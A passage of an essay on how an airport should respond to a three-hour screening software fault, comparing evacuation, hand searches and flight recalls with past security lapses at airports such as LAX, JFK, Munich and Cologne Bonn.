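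Schneier (2010), in *Fixing a Security Problem Isn't Always the Right Answer*, questioned whether clearing the secure area is always worth it. The invented figures in this scenario give his view some support if the fault is an accident. With one attempted threat in a 12-hour day, the chance that a three-hour fault let one through is about one in six. The airport accepts roughly the same risk every two and a half days with working software, without clearing the terminal. But if someone caused the fault on purpose, they probably did so to bring something in. The airport is unlikely to know within the first hour whether the fault was deliberate, so I expect most authorities would clear the terminal.

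 The risk of being wrong is too lopsided to wait.

In past lapses, the amount of disruption depended heavily on whether staff could find the person or bag concerned. In Melbourne in 2023, staff let a bag through unchecked, used CCTV to find its owner and paused screening for about 40 minutes, as The New Daily (2023) reported. In Adelaide, guards noticed that the lights on a walk-through scanner were off, but not everyone who had passed through could be identified on CCTV, so the airport emptied the whole terminal, according to InDaily's *Security breach prompts Adelaide Airport chaos, delays* (2022). The Week's *Thousands of passengers forced to be rescreened at Brisbane domestic airport security* (2025) describes the same outcome after a fault in one metal detector.

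The closest parallel to the scenario occurred at Cologne Bonn Airport in February 2026. Connor (2026), in *Germany*, cites a broadcaster's report that scanners installed the day before had flagged a suspicious bag, but the conveyor returned it to the passenger, who disappeared into the secure area. The failure was in sorting the bag after the scanners had detected it. The account does not mention an attack.

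Terminal layout also affects how much of an airport has to be cleared. One faulty metal detector in Terminal 4 at Los Angeles led the airport to clear five terminals, according to Los Angeles World Airports' *LAX Comments on Terminal Evacuations* (2002). The same day, the airport's director closed two tunnels between terminals to confine any future breach to one building, as Los Angeles World Airports' *Airport Official Orders Closure of Tunnels Connecting Southside Passenger Terminals* (2002) explains. Passengers changing terminals lost a convenient route. At JFK in 2012, a metal detector problem closed only Terminal 7, according to CBS News' *TSA screening problem forces evacuation at JFK*.

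| Airport | Lapse | Reported disruption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 2002 | Metal detector not working | Five terminals cleared, about 400 flights affected | Los Angeles World Airports |
| JFK, 2012 | Metal detector not working | Terminal closed for about two hours | CBS News |
| Munich, 2018 | One unchecked passenger | About 330 flights cancelled, over 32,000 passengers stranded | DW |
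| Adelaide, 2022 | Walk-through scanner fault | About 2,000 people rescreened, 11 flights late | InDaily |
| Melbourne, 2023 | One unchecked bag | Screening paused for about 40 minutes | The New Daily |
| Brisbane, 2025 | Metal detector fault | Thousands rescreened, about 10 flights late | The Week |
| Cologne Bonn, 2026 | Flagged bag returned to its owner | No departures for about 2.5 hours, some 800 passengers affected | Connor |

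Munich's airport chief estimated the cost at more than €1 million. The Local (2019) later reported "millions of euros". The first figure is only about €31 per stranded passenger, so it probably leaves out much of what airlines and travellers lost.

### Screening everyone again

In most of these cases, staff could send people back through other machines that worked. The invented airport cannot, because all five of its lanes run the faulty software. Officers must search bags by hand until the airport has restored a verified version. Twenty officers who each take three minutes per bag can search 400 bags an hour. If the owners of 1,200 bags are still in the terminal, searching those bags takes three hours, and another 2,400 bags arrive in the public hall in that time. The checkpoint would then have spare capacity for only 50 bags an hour, so it could not clear the backlog that day, and airlines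 would have to cancel flights.

The airport could narrow the search by running all 2,400 saved scans through a verified copy of the software on a separate computer. At a 10% false alarm rate, the copy would flag about 240 bags, and staff could look for their owners first. It would still miss 10% of the threats, and the method works only if the scans are unaltered and the airport can link each one to a passenger. Keeping those links takes storage and reduces passengers' privacy. Someone who entered on a false crew record, as the FlyCASS flaw might have allowed, would leave no scan to check.

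Police also have to search the empty terminal for hidden items before anyone can go back in. When Los Angeles cleared Terminal 1 after a power failure in 2019, the search took about an hour, and passenger screening began ten minutes later, according to Los Angeles World Airports.

Meanwhile, the people who have left the sterile area stand in a hall that anyone can enter. In June 2023, a technical error at Dallas Fort Worth triggered a recorded message telling passengers to leave a terminal, and hundreds gathered outside the checkpoints. Axios noted that such a crowd is itself a security risk. Sheldon Jacobson, a researcher who helped develop PreCheck, told Axios that clearing the terminal might still be the best option because a bomb on an aircraft is the bigger danger. His argument is strongest when staff suspect an attack. Either way, an airport can reduce the risk to the crowd by posting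 police in several halls before ordering people to leave, then spreading people across those halls.

### Flights that have already left

The owners of the other 1,200 bags are on aircraft or have landed. A plane still on the ground can come back. During the 2012 lapse at JFK, officials recalled two planes from the runway, according to TIME's *Unplugged Metal Detector Forces Evacuation at JFK Airport*. If a plane is in the air, officials usually check its passengers on arrival. After the 2017 lapse at JFK, TSA identified three passengers who had set off a metal detector without receiving the required second check, and dealt with them at their destination, as TIME reported.

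If nobody knows which passenger to look for, the whole flight may have to go through security after landing. About 200 people on a Qantas flight from Sydney to Melbourne did so in 2022, according to The Independent. In 2002, officers in Detroit checked 83 passengers and searched their plane for a man who had slipped into a terminal at Chicago O'Hare, but they did not find him (Security Sales & Integration, *Man Breaches Security at O'Hare*, 2002).

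Staff at the destination airport need to know about a screening failure before the passengers leave the plane. The Los Angeles Times' *Terminal Evacuated After Lapse in Security* describes a 2001 case at Burbank in which passengers from a badly screened Phoenix flight had already mixed with others in the terminal. Burbank had to clear the building for 45 minutes because of a mistake at another airport.

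These measures suit a fault that lasted hours. After a six-month fault, nearly everyone who passed through would have left the destination airport long ago, so meeting planes would not help with past flights. The airport could still rerun any scans it has kept to learn whether anyone exploited the fault, and it would need to warn every other airport that runs the same version of the software.
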